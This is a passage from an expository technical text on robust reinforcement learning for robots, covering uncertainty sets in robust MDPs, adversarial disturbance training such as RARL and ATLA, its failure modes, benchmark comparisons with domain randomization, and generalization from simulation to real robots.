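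The worst case can be hard to compute when many unknowns depend on each other. If all the uncertainty comes from a single friction value, a designer can evaluate a fixed policy at many values between the limits. This quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added, since ten values for each of ten parameters make ten billion worlds.

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the two rectangular kinds of set are the only ones that work with a Bellman equation for all possible rewards. This is because the equation takes a separate minimum for each state, so a single model in the set has to be the worst one for every state at once. In the ramp example no such model exists, because climbing is least likely to succeed at $p = 0.3$ and sliding at $p = 0.7$.

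When the set isn't rectangular, value iteration still converges, but to the values for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the ramp, it returns 0.09. This is a valid guarantee, because a larger set can only lower the worst case, but it may be far below what the policy would achieve.

### Less pessimistic sets

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to keep some of the dependence between states with a *factor model*. Every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same few distributions, called factors:

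$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u^i_{sa}\, w_i(s').$$

The shares $u^i_{sa}$ are known and the factors $w_i$ are uncertain. The adversary can choose each factor separately, but a change to one factor affects every state that uses it. Under these conditions, Goyal and Grand-Clement compute the best policy efficiently with a form of value iteration. The policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

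They compared the factor-model policy in two numerical examples with a robust policy for a set that was rectangular by state, and report that the factor-model policy had better returns in both the worst case and the nominal world. If the worst case is taken over the factor set, the better worst-case return is expected, because the factor-model policy is optimal for that set. The better nominal return is stronger evidence that the rectangular set had made the other policy too cautious.

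The 2024 analysis, which Grand-Clément also co-wrote, changes how we should interpret that result. It shows that factor models fit a Bellman equation only if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. In that case, the worst-case return of a policy is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains the factor set. To see why, write the value of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{r} u^i_{sa} \sum_{s'} w_i(s')\, v(s').$$

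The adversary minimizes each inner sum. The minimizing factor $w_i$ depends only on the values $v$, so it is the same for every state and action, and letting the adversary choose it again in each state does not change the worst case. A well-chosen rectangular set would have given the same worst-case returns, so the factor model's advantage in the experiments must come from describing the uncertainty more tightly than the rectangular set it was compared with.

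Factor models also can't represent the ramp example. Climbing leads to the crate or to failure, and sliding leads to the finish or to failure. Failure is the only outcome the two stages have in common, so any factor they share must always lead to failure and can't be uncertain.

Another approach limits how many states can differ from their nominal transition probabilities. Researchers call one such set "lightning does not strike twice". For example, if a robot crosses ten patches of ground, each with a nominal success rate of 95% and a worst-case rate of 80%, the approach limits how many patches can fall below 95%.

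| Patches that can be at their worst | Chance of crossing all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| At most two | 42% |
| All ten (rectangular) | 11% |

Limiting the number of bad patches makes sense if their causes are separate and rarely occur together, but not if rain could make all ten slippery at once. The calculation must also track how many bad patches the robot has already met, because the danger ahead depends on that count. In 2016 Mannor and co-workers generalized this kind of limit as *k-rectangularity*. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the computation can stay efficient if the designers add the relevant history, such as the count, to the robot's state.

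### Building the set from data

Designers usually estimate the transition probabilities from records and then include every distribution within a certain distance of the estimate. Ho and colleagues use sets of the form

$$\sum_a d_a(p_{sa}, \hat p_{sa}) \le \kappa,$$

where $\hat p_{sa}$ is the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, $d_a$ is a measure of distance and $\kappa$ is a budget that the adversary divides among the actions in that state. This set is rectangular by state, and the walking example with the shared number $x$ works in a similar way.

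The measure of distance matters most for events that never occurred in the records. The 1-norm, a common choice, adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, so the adversary can give a small probability to a fall even if the robot has never fallen. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, also common, depends on the ratio of the new probability to the estimated one. If the estimate is zero, any positive probability makes the divergence infinite, so the set excludes falls. If the robot has few recorded steps and no falls, the resulting policy could therefore ignore the risk of falling.

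If a set of models built from data contains the true model with a probability of 95%, the robust policy earns at least its calculated worst-case return with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever the true model is in the set, the policy's return in that model can't be below its minimum over the set.

The main cost of robustness in samples is the data needed to make the set small. Suppose the robot takes $n$ fast test steps and 5% of them end in a fall. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives an upper limit for the true chance of falling that holds with 95% confidence:

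$$0.05 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The table uses this limit as the worst case for fast walking and keeps the guaranteed return of slow walking at 8.47.

| Fast test steps | Falls | Upper limit | Guaranteed return of fast walking | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 20.8% | 6.96 | Slow |
| 160 | 8 | 14.7% | 8.62 | Fast |
| 600 | 30 | 10.0% | 10.53 | Fast |
| 15,000 | 750 | 6.0% | 12.99 | Fast |

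Halving the margin above 5% takes four times as many steps. The limit also depends on the statistical method, because Hoeffding's inequality is cautious for rare events. After 3 falls in 60 steps, an exact binomial calculation gives a limit of only 12.4%. The guaranteed return of fast walking would then be 9.45, and the robot could walk fast after 60 steps, whereas Hoeffding's looser limit from the same data makes it walk slowly.

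Larger problems need more data for two reasons. First, the limits for all state-action pairs have to hold at once. With 1,000 pairs, this multiplies the number of tests per pair by about 3.3, so estimating one probability per pair with a margin of 10 percentage points takes about half a million test steps in total. Second, if each action can lead to many different states, there are more probabilities to estimate. After $n$ tests of a pair, the average total error of the estimated distribution over $S$ next states is at most $\sqrt{(S-1)/n}$, so keeping this limit at 0.1 with 101 possible next states takes 10,000 tests of each pair.

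These calculations cover only the errors from limited data. If the estimates come from a simulator, running it longer makes the set smaller but doesn't bring its centre closer to the real robot. The designers then have to add a margin for the reality gap, and they can't determine its size from simulated data.

### Faster updates

Value iteration has to solve the adversary's problem for every state in every round. General-purpose optimization software can do this, but it is slow, which is why much recent work is on faster methods.

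Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for some sets the minimum becomes a simple penalty. Take a set that is rectangular by pair and contains all distributions within a 1-norm distance $\beta_{sa}$ of the estimate. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the update is

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p_{sa}(s')\, v(s') \;-\; \gamma\, \beta_{sa}\, \frac{\max v - \min v}{2} \Big].$$

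The first part is the ordinary update. The penalty is how much the adversary lowers the value by moving a probability of $\beta_{sa}/2$ from the best state to the worst. For fast walking, raising the chance of falling from 5% to 20% is a distance of 0.30, because one probability rises by 0.15 and another falls by 0.15. The penalty is therefore $0.9 \times 0.15\,v = 0.135\,v$. Subtracting it from the ordinary update, $2 + 0.855\,v$, gives $2 + 0.72\,v$, as before.

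The formula is exact if the resulting probabilities are valid. If the best state in the whole problem isn't a likely next state, the formula can have the adversary take away more probability than that state has, which makes the penalty too large. Kumar, Levy and colleagues also cover the case where some transitions are impossible. For sets that are rectangular by state, the penalty also depends on the policy and is smaller when the policy spreads its choices over several actions. They report that a round of robust value iteration then takes about as long as an ordinary one for the most common distances.

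Ho and colleagues developed a method in 2026 for a wider range of sets that are rectangular by state. It replaces the max-min problem in each state with several simpler ones. To push a state's value down to some level, the adversary has to bring every action down to that level, because the policy could otherwise use a better action. For each action, the method finds the smallest change to the estimated distribution that does this. If the changes add up to less than the budget $\kappa$, the adversary can push the value lower, and if they add up to more, it can't reach that level. A search finds the level at which the changes use up the budget exactly. In the walking example with the shared $x$, the adversary uses 59% of its budget on fast steps and 41% on slow ones, which brings the value of both down to 8.88.

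Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software. The algorithms often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP, so running time is no longer a strong reason to avoid robust planning for these sets. Other researchers have developed policy gradient methods for robust MDPs. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 version by Li and co-workers that handles general sets but requires more computation.

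All these methods store a value for every state, which is practical for a stock-keeping problem but not for most robots. Ten sensor readings with 100 possible levels each give $10^{20}$ states. For robots, researchers therefore use neural networks to approximate the policy, and often the adversary too, but this loses the guarantees of exact value iteration.

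## What does training against an adversary add?

In this section, an adversary is a second neural network that learns to disturb the policy at every time step, unlike the adversary in PAIRED, which designed a maze before each episode. Such an adversary can find harmful disturbances that random sampling rarely produces. Policies trained against one also cope better with changed mass and friction than policies trained in a single undisturbed world. The evidence that adversarial training works better than domain randomization is much weaker, and adversarial training often goes wrong.

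### Treating a wrong mass as a force

Domain randomization draws a mass and keeps it for the whole episode. Control engineers often treat the same uncertainty as a force that changes from moment to moment. Take a pendulum one metre long. The designers believe that it weighs 1 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.01, but it really weighs 3 kg and the coefficient is 0.3. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright, $T$ for the motor torque and $g$ for gravity, the real pendulum moves according to

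$$\ddot\theta = \underbrace{-0.01\,\dot\theta + g\sin\theta + T}_{\text{the designers' pendulum}} + \,w, \qquad w = -\tfrac{2}{3}\,T - 0.09\,\dot\theta.$$

The heavy pendulum therefore moves exactly as the light one would if an opponent cancelled two thirds of every motor command and added some drag. Random noise doesn't reproduce this effect well, because it helps the motor as often as it hinders it. A policy that withstands every disturbance $w$ up to a sufficient size can handle the heavy pendulum, even if nobody listed mass among the unknowns.

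*Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which Morimoto and Doya presented in 2000 and published in a journal in 2005, turned this idea into a learning method. One learner, the actor, chooses the torque, and another, the disturber, chooses $w$. The actor tries to maximize the total of $r + c\,w^2$ over time and the disturber tries to minimize it, so the $c\,w^2$ term penalizes the disturber for large disturbances. If $c$ is too small, the penalty is too weak for the problem to have a solution.

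The method comes from H-infinity control. In that theory, a controlled system that turns disturbances into errors with a gain of at most $G$ is guaranteed to stay stable under any stable modelling error with a gain below $1/G$. On a linearized pendulum, the learned controller came very close to the one the theory prescribes.

Morimoto and Doya then trained a standard controller and a robust one to swing up the full pendulum, using the 1 kg model above. The standard controller needed fewer swings on that model, but it failed on the 3 kg pendulum with the higher friction, where the robust controller still succeeded. This was a single simulated comparison, but it shows that a controller that tolerates changed physics can perform worse on the model it was trained on.

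### Two networks trained in turn

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks and simulated walking robots. Their method, RARL, is a *zero-sum game*, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(s_t),\; w_t \sim \nu(s_t).$$

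Here $\nu$ is the adversary and $w_t$ the force it applies. Training works as follows:

1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The program freezes the adversary and runs episodes in which the policy drives the motors while the adversary pushes the robot. It updates the policy to raise the return, and repeats this a set number of times.
3. The program freezes the policy and runs new episodes. It updates the adversary with the same learning algorithm to lower the return.
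4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for 500 rounds on most tasks.

The designers decide where the forces act and how large they can be. For example, the adversary could push a one-legged hopper only on its foot, and a two-legged walker on both feet. When a pole on a cart was already tilting, the adversary learned to push it further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

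Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. The table gives the average return of the best policy of each kind, tested without disturbances.

| Task | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1000 | 1000 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimming | 358 | 354 |
| Hopping | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walking | 5418 | 5854 |

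The adversary raised the best return by 7% in running and 8% in walking and made little difference elsewhere. Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL did better on all four moving robots, so part of its benefit came from more reliable training.

The team then changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction after training. The ordinary policies' returns fell considerably when the friction changed, while RARL's held up better. When mass and friction changed together, RARL was ahead for most combinations on the hopper and the runner. But the only baseline was the same learning algorithm trained in one undisturbed world. No policy in the comparison trained with random forces or masses, so the experiment shows that training with disturbances helps, but not that an adversary has to choose them.

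### Disturbing the actions

An adversary can also alter the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied two versions of this, both with the adversary's strength set by a number $\alpha$. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy version, the robot always carries out a blend, $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$, where $a$ is the policy's action and $\bar a$ is the adversary's.

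Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy commands +1 and the adversary commands −1. In the probabilistic version, the motor receives +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the noisy version, it always receives 0.8. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push, and the noisy version to a constant opposing force or a wrong mass.

Only the probabilistic version has a strong guarantee. If each round computes the policy's best response exactly, the values converge to those of the Nash equilibrium. At least one optimal policy is also deterministic. This version is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, so it is pessimistic in the same way.

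In the noisy version, the best policy may have to act at random. For example, suppose the reward is the square of the movement, so left and right are equally good, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the policy always commands +1, the adversary chooses −1 and the robot stands still. A policy that chooses +1 or −1 by coin toss guarantees an average reward of 0.25.

Neither version's convergence guarantee holds with neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call their deep-learning method a heuristic. In most of their simulated tasks, both versions beat ordinary training, both when the mass changed and when nothing changed. Again, the baseline was trained without randomized physics.

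### Disturbing the observations

Sensor errors need a different model, because they leave the robot's real situation unchanged. A car with a slight error in its satellite navigation may hit a wall by following a route that would be safe from its reported position. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let an adversary give the agent any false reading $\hat s$, within set limits, in place of the true state $s$.

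For a fixed policy, repeated updates like those of robust value iteration find the worst false readings. But there may be no best policy, because protecting the robot in one state can mean doing worse in another. Zhang and colleagues did prove a limit on how much return a policy can lose:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\, R_{\max}\; \max_{s,\,\hat s}\, D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

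$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward, and $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to any set of actions under the true and the false reading. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the coefficient of $R_{\max}$ is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $D_{TV}$ is below about 0.01.

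It did suggest a practical method of penalizing the policy during training if its action changes a lot between nearby readings. The table compares this smoothing penalty with ordinary training and with a simpler method that feeds the policy false readings in half of the training steps. "Attacked" is the average return under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, attacked | Walker, undisturbed | Walker, attacked | Humanoid, undisturbed | Humanoid, attacked |
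|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3168 | 734 | 4620 | 914 | 5271 | 884 |
| False readings in half the steps | 174 | 42 | −11 | −12 | 234 | 98 |
| Smoothing penalty | 3523 | 1403 | 4912 | 2468 | 6624 | 6074 |

Training on false readings made the policies perform badly even when nobody attacked them. The smoothing penalty made them far more robust without lowering their return when undisturbed, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed the gain over at least 15 training runs per task.

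*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a method, called ATLA, that trains an adversary to give the policy false state readings. While the policy is frozen, finding the most harmful readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so a second network can learn to do it. Training alternates between the two networks, as in RARL.

### How the training goes wrong

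The game between policy and adversary always has an equilibrium when the sets of states and actions are finite, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes, but training may never reach it.

Alternating updates between a robot and its adversary can cycle without settling. For example, a robot might brace against a push from the left or the right, earning 1 if it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. If it learns to brace against the left, the adversary learns to push from the right. The robot then switches sides, and the adversary follows. Bracing for either side with equal probability would guarantee 0.5 on average, but a robot that always trains fully against the latest adversary never learns this strategy.

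An adversary that is too strong teaches the robot to do nothing. For example, a robot might earn 10 points for crossing a room, lose 20 for falling, and earn 0 for standing still. If the adversary can topple it in 20% of attempts, walking is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ points on average. At 40%, walking is worth −2, so the robot does better by standing still and stops practicing walking. Tessler and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole.

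Performance depends on how often the policy and the adversary are each updated, as well as on the size of the adversary's forces. Tessler and colleagues normally updated the policy several times for each update of the adversary. When they reversed the ratio, performance fell, although in theory the order makes no difference in the probabilistic version. They suggest that either the policy received fewer updates or the stronger adversary drove it to a poor solution early.

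A policy can also overfit to its opponent. Pinto and colleagues rejected a fixed adversary for this reason, but an adversary that learns still presents only one style of attack at a time. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues reported that new adversaries could easily exploit policies trained against a single adversary, and that these policies weren't consistently robust to changes in physics.

### Remedies

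Vinitsky and co-workers trained a population of adversaries from different starting weights and drew one at random during training. In the bracing game, a robot that may meet either a left-pusher or a right-pusher gains nothing by committing to one side. In their experiments, policies trained against a population were more robust than those trained against a single adversary, and about as robust as those trained with domain randomization.

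Another remedy is to start with a weak adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) adjusts how consistently the adversary picks its most harmful action. A common way is to choose each disturbance with a probability proportional to $e^{h/\tau}$, where $h$ is the harm it does and $\tau$ is the temperature. If one push lowers the policy's score by 10 points and another has no effect on it, the adversary picks the harmful one 52% of the time at a temperature of 100, 88% at 5, and almost always at 1. Lowering the temperature during training gradually shifts the disturbances from random to nearly worst-case.

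*Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses the problem that an adversary can learn faster than the policy and become too aggressive. It trains the adversary to achieve a high ratio of harm to disturbance, so larger forces help the adversary only if they do proportionately more harm. This is similar to Morimoto and Doya's penalty on disturbances. The method improved robustness to forces and to an incorrect mass, most clearly on a double pendulum. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) instead adds noise to the weight updates so that training explores many pairs of policy and adversary.

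RARL still needs tuning for each task. Chen, Hu and colleagues rebuilt it for a benchmark in *RobustRLlib* (2026). For the walking robots, capping the adversary's force at 5 newtons was enough to make it work with equal training for the policy and the adversary. For one version of a car-racing task, they held the adversary back for the first 300,000 steps, set its force to zero half the time, and trained the policy five times as often.

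### Robustness without an adversary

Many learning algorithms already give the policy a bonus for varying its actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common example, maximizes the return plus a multiple of the policy's *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In 2021 Eysenbach and Levine proved that this bonus alone provides a kind of robustness.

The simplest case has one decision between two actions and an adversary that changes the rewards. It can lower the reward of action $a$ by $\delta(a)$, as long as $e^{\delta(a)}$ adds up to no more than 2 over both actions. To take more from one action, it has to give something back on the other. The policy's worst-case average reward is then exactly

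$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \log 2,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy. Maximizing reward plus entropy therefore maximizes the worst case. If the actions normally pay 1 and 0.8, always taking the first guarantees only 0.31, because the adversary can concentrate on it. Taking the first action 55% of the time and the second 45% guarantees about 0.9.

Robots need protection against changed physics more than against changed rewards, but the result for physics is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine proved that an entropy-regularized objective is a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of transition models. Raising the bound raises the guaranteed worst-case return, but the bound may be far below the true value. It applies only if rewards are positive, and training has to use the logarithm of the reward plus a bonus for unpredictable next states, which engineers don't normally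 do. The set of models comes from the mathematics rather than from measured ranges of friction or mass, so the real robot may lie outside it. The guarantee also covers a policy that chooses actions with some randomness, which engineers often switch off on the real robot.

### Does an adversary beat randomization?

Chen and colleagues compared 20 learning methods, 14 of them designed for robustness, under 220 changes such as altered gravity or motor strength. On their scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert or another good reference policy about 100. The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but by only 5.1 under the most severe, where all methods did much worse.

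Tests on the hopper measured four kinds of disturbance separately. Among methods that learn in a simulator, domain randomization built on SAC did best with changed physics and with delays. An extended version of ATLA, with a smoothing penalty and memory, did best with disturbed observations and actions, although its adversary had changed only the observations. RARL did not come first in any category, including changed physics, which its adversary's forces are meant to cover.

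These rankings don't isolate the effect of the adversary, because the methods differ in other ways too:

| Method | Base algorithm | Training steps | Memory | Disturbance in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | SAC | 1 million | No | Gravity, body and motor strength vary by 10% |
| RARL | PPO or TRPO | 2 million | No | Forces of up to 5 newtons |
| Extended ATLA | PPO | About 5 million | 100 steps | False observations |

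SAC generally did better than PPO on the walking tasks, and SAC's entropy bonus may add some robustness. Three of the five tests of changed physics altered motor strength, and the randomized policy had trained with varied motor strength. The extended ATLA had more training and a memory, so its adversary may explain little of its lead. When several disturbances occurred together, its score fell below half of its undisturbed level in both hopping and pushing.

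On two harder robot tasks, the benchmark compared methods using the same base algorithm and matched amounts of training. SPiDR, which has no adversary, achieved the best balance of performance and safety. It combines domain randomization with a penalty for actions whose outcome differs between the simulated worlds. In a test where a robot arm opens a drawer, SPiDR matched plain randomization's 99.6% success rate and stayed within the safety limit for the arm's joints in 84% of episodes, whereas plain randomization never did.

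The benchmark doesn't include a policy trained with random pushes of the same strength as RARL's, which would be the fairest test of whether the pushes need to be learned. For now, randomized physics is the better first choice when the simulator's parameters may be wrong, because it is simpler to train and no benchmark here shows RARL outperforming it.

Adversaries are more clearly useful for testing a finished policy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random sensor noise lowered the ordinary hopper's return only from 3168 to 2915, while the most damaging attack within the same limits lowered it to 734, a weakness that a test with random noise would have missed. A policy that withstands such an attack might still fail against a better adversary.

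## What happens when the real world lies outside the simulated ones?

The real world can lie outside the simulated ones in two ways. The real value of a setting that the engineers varied, such as mass, may fall outside the range used in training. Or the simulator may leave out an effect, such as play in the gears or soft ground, so that no combination of settings reproduces the real machine. The proofs above assume that the real world is one of the training worlds, so they don't apply in either case. In practice, policies often still work slightly outside their training ranges, and random forces during training can prepare them for some missing effects.

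### Just beyond the range

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for the humanoid robot TOCABI. Some of the policies used ordinary domain randomization, which varied, among other things, the mass of each body part from 0.6 to 1.4 times its nominal value. The team tested these policies in 2,048 simulated worlds drawn from the training ranges, then in 2,048 drawn from ranges about 10% wider, where masses went from 0.56 to 1.44 times nominal. The success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.5%, so failures rose from 120 to 216.

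Most settings went only slightly outside their training ranges in this test. If the ranges for six settings are each 10% wider than in training, and the program draws values uniformly and independently, then 56% of the test worlds still have all six values inside the training ranges. However, the published test ranges for the motor controllers' gains are wider by far more than 10%, and the figures for floor friction are inconsistent. The extra failures may therefore come from a few large changes as well as many small ones.

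Further outside the training range, how much performance drops depends on the setting. The *RAPTOR* policy, for example, kept control of a simulated drone at thrust levels far beyond those it was trained on, but held its height poorly. Peng and colleagues claimed in 2017 that randomized policies can adapt to dynamics that differ significantly from those in training. Their success on a real arm can't confirm this, because the arm's true settings may have been inside the 95 ranges used in training.

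Cha and colleagues also measured how the width of the ranges affects accuracy, using three sets of ranges for TOCABI. The last row gives the root-mean-square error in forward speed.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each body part, times nominal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay of commands | up to 5 ms | up to 10 ms | up to 15 ms |
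| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The narrow ranges did worst, although the test apparently used nominal settings. This is probably because the test ran in a different simulator from training, and two simulators can behave differently even with the same settings. The team attributes the weaker performance with wide ranges to overcautious behaviour. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed with range width, so the best width also depends on which part of the task matters most.

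### How many worlds are enough?

Even a world within the randomized ranges is new to the policy unless training happened to include it. This hardly matters for a single friction value, since a policy trained at 0.5 and 0.7 will probably manage 0.6. Layouts of rooms and obstacles differ in more complicated ways, and researchers first used video games to measure how many layouts a policy must train on to handle new ones.

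In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The team trained agents on fixed sets of levels for the same number of steps, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They did the same with randomly generated mazes.

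| Training levels | CoinRun, larger network: training levels | CoinRun, larger network: new levels | CoinRun, smaller network: new levels | Mazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 67% | not tested |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 73% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% | 78% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% | 88% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% | 90% | 99% |

Agents trained on 100 levels had almost perfect scores in training but failed a third of the new levels. The number of levels needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, the larger network needed about 4,000 to come close to its best result, while the mazes required 64,000 to 128,000.

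Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen and found that agents had to train on up to 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on training levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete one level to reach the next. In most games the agents got through the first several levels, but when the order became random, they showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

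More levels can't teach a policy about something the generator never varies. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so a policy that ignores the coin and runs to the right, avoiding obstacles, would still collect it in training, however many levels there were. Variety therefore depends on the generator as well as the number of worlds. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) points out that nobody had systematically studied how the choice of map generator affects navigation policies.

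Current work applies the same idea to homes and robot bodies. *Physical AI* reports that increasing the number of generated houses from 10 to 10,000 improved household robots' performance in the ProcTHOR system. It adds that varied scenes can prevent overfitting better than an exact copy of one real room, but that the simulator still needs adequate contact physics.

The clearest measurements for robot bodies come from *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025). Its team generated 1,012 simulated humanoid, four-legged and six-legged robots with different limb lengths, numbers of knees and joint limits. They trained a specialist policy for each robot, then trained one policy to copy the specialists, with a description of the robot's body as an extra input. They held back a fifth of the robots for testing.

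Increasing the number of training robots of one type from about 13 to about 270 could double the reward on new robots of that type. Four-legged and six-legged robots stopped benefiting after about 100, while humanoids were still improving at the end. Adding robots helped more than collecting more data from a small fixed set. The final policy also walked on two real robots that were not in the training set, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1. The Go2 walked with a stable limp when one of its knees was restricted by 20%.

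Other teams start from existing robot designs. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) generated up to 10 million variations of 50 legged robots per training run, making the variations more extreme as the policy improved. They report that the policy transferred to unseen real robots without further training. *H-Zero* (2025) mixes existing humanoid models and doubles the usual ranges for their physical settings, which takes less tuning than inventing robots from scratch.

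Training on a wide enough variety of generated robots can also prepare a policy for robots the generator could not have produced. Liu and colleagues note that some of the robots in their *LocoFormer* tests did not follow the design rules used to generate the training set. The Berkeley Humanoid, for example, has two angled hip joints, while the generated two-legged robots had at most one.

### Why perfect training can still mislead

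A limited set of training worlds also creates a problem that better optimization can't fix. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain it with the example of a robot that has to feed the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can find the otters 95% of the time in any zoo by looking through the window of every enclosure, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read every map correctly in the training zoos, so training favours the map, even if the robot would misread 20% of the maps in new zoos and do better there by looking through the windows.

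The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But many rules for reading maps fit the training zoos equally well, and they disagree about new ones. If $D$ is the training data and $M$ is one possible account of how all zoos work, the expected return in a new zoo is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid D)}\,[J_M(\pi)],$$

provided that the prior probabilities behind $p(M \mid D)$ are right. This is the hidden-world problem from the discussion of memory policies, except that the agent's limited experience hides the world instead of its sensors. Looking through the windows is like action T in the ten-step example, since a specialist that could read every map would never need it.

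Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an agent that guesses what a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong guess and continues until it is right. The trained agent always gives the same answer for the same picture. If that answer is wrong for a new picture, the agent repeats it until time runs out.

Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and an agent has at most 20 guesses. Always guessing the likelier label loses 4 points on average. An agent with memory can switch after a wrong guess, so it loses 0.2 on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then chooses the likelier label two thirds of the time and loses about 0.8 on average.

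Randomness can help for the same reason in other tasks. In CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved results on new levels more than standard techniques for reducing overfitting did. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general bonus for randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on what the agent is uncertain about.

The LEEP method trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels. It penalizes each policy for straying from a combination of all four that keeps any action at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat ordinary training on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, the ordinary agent became worse on new mazes than an untrained one, while LEEP avoided this decline.

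### What no setting can reproduce

More worlds from the same simulator don't help if the simulator leaves out an important effect. Suppose a simulated joint has inertia $I$ and damping $c$, while the real joint has a little more damping and also behaves like a weak spring. With $q$ for the joint angle, $\tau$ for the motor torque and $k$ for the spring's stiffness, the real joint moves according to

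$$I\ddot q = \tau - c\,\dot q \;\underbrace{-\;\Delta c\,\dot q}_{\text{wrong setting}}\;\underbrace{-\;k(q - q_0)}_{\text{missing effect}}.$$

As with the heavy pendulum in the previous section, both errors amount to an extra torque on the simulated joint. Varying the damping can reproduce the torque from the wrong damping setting but not the spring's, because a spring pulls on a joint at rest away from $q_0$, where the damping torque is zero. Cha and colleagues show that the same holds for a whole robot. Any change in the simulator's settings is equivalent to adding torques that depend on the robot's state, but the simulator's equations limit which torques these changes can produce.

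If engineers know about an effect, they can sometimes find a simulator setting for it. The ankles of the Atlas R1 humanoid tend to stick before they move, so the *HuMBLE* (2026) project randomized that robot's joint friction. For unknown effects, engineers can apply extra forces to the simulated robot without modeling what causes them.

### Random forces

The simplest version draws a new random force for each joint and each loose object at every time step. These forces poorly imitate a steady error such as a wrong mass, but they push the robot into many positions it wouldn't otherwise reach, so training includes recovering from them.

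*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared random forces with domain randomization on a seven-jointed arm. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. Domain randomization had 31 to 67 settings, depending on the task, and took several days to tune, while random forces had 7 to 13 and took a few hours. The table shows the success of policies without memory on the real arm. Each reaching or pushing result comes from 21 trials, and each sliding result from seven.

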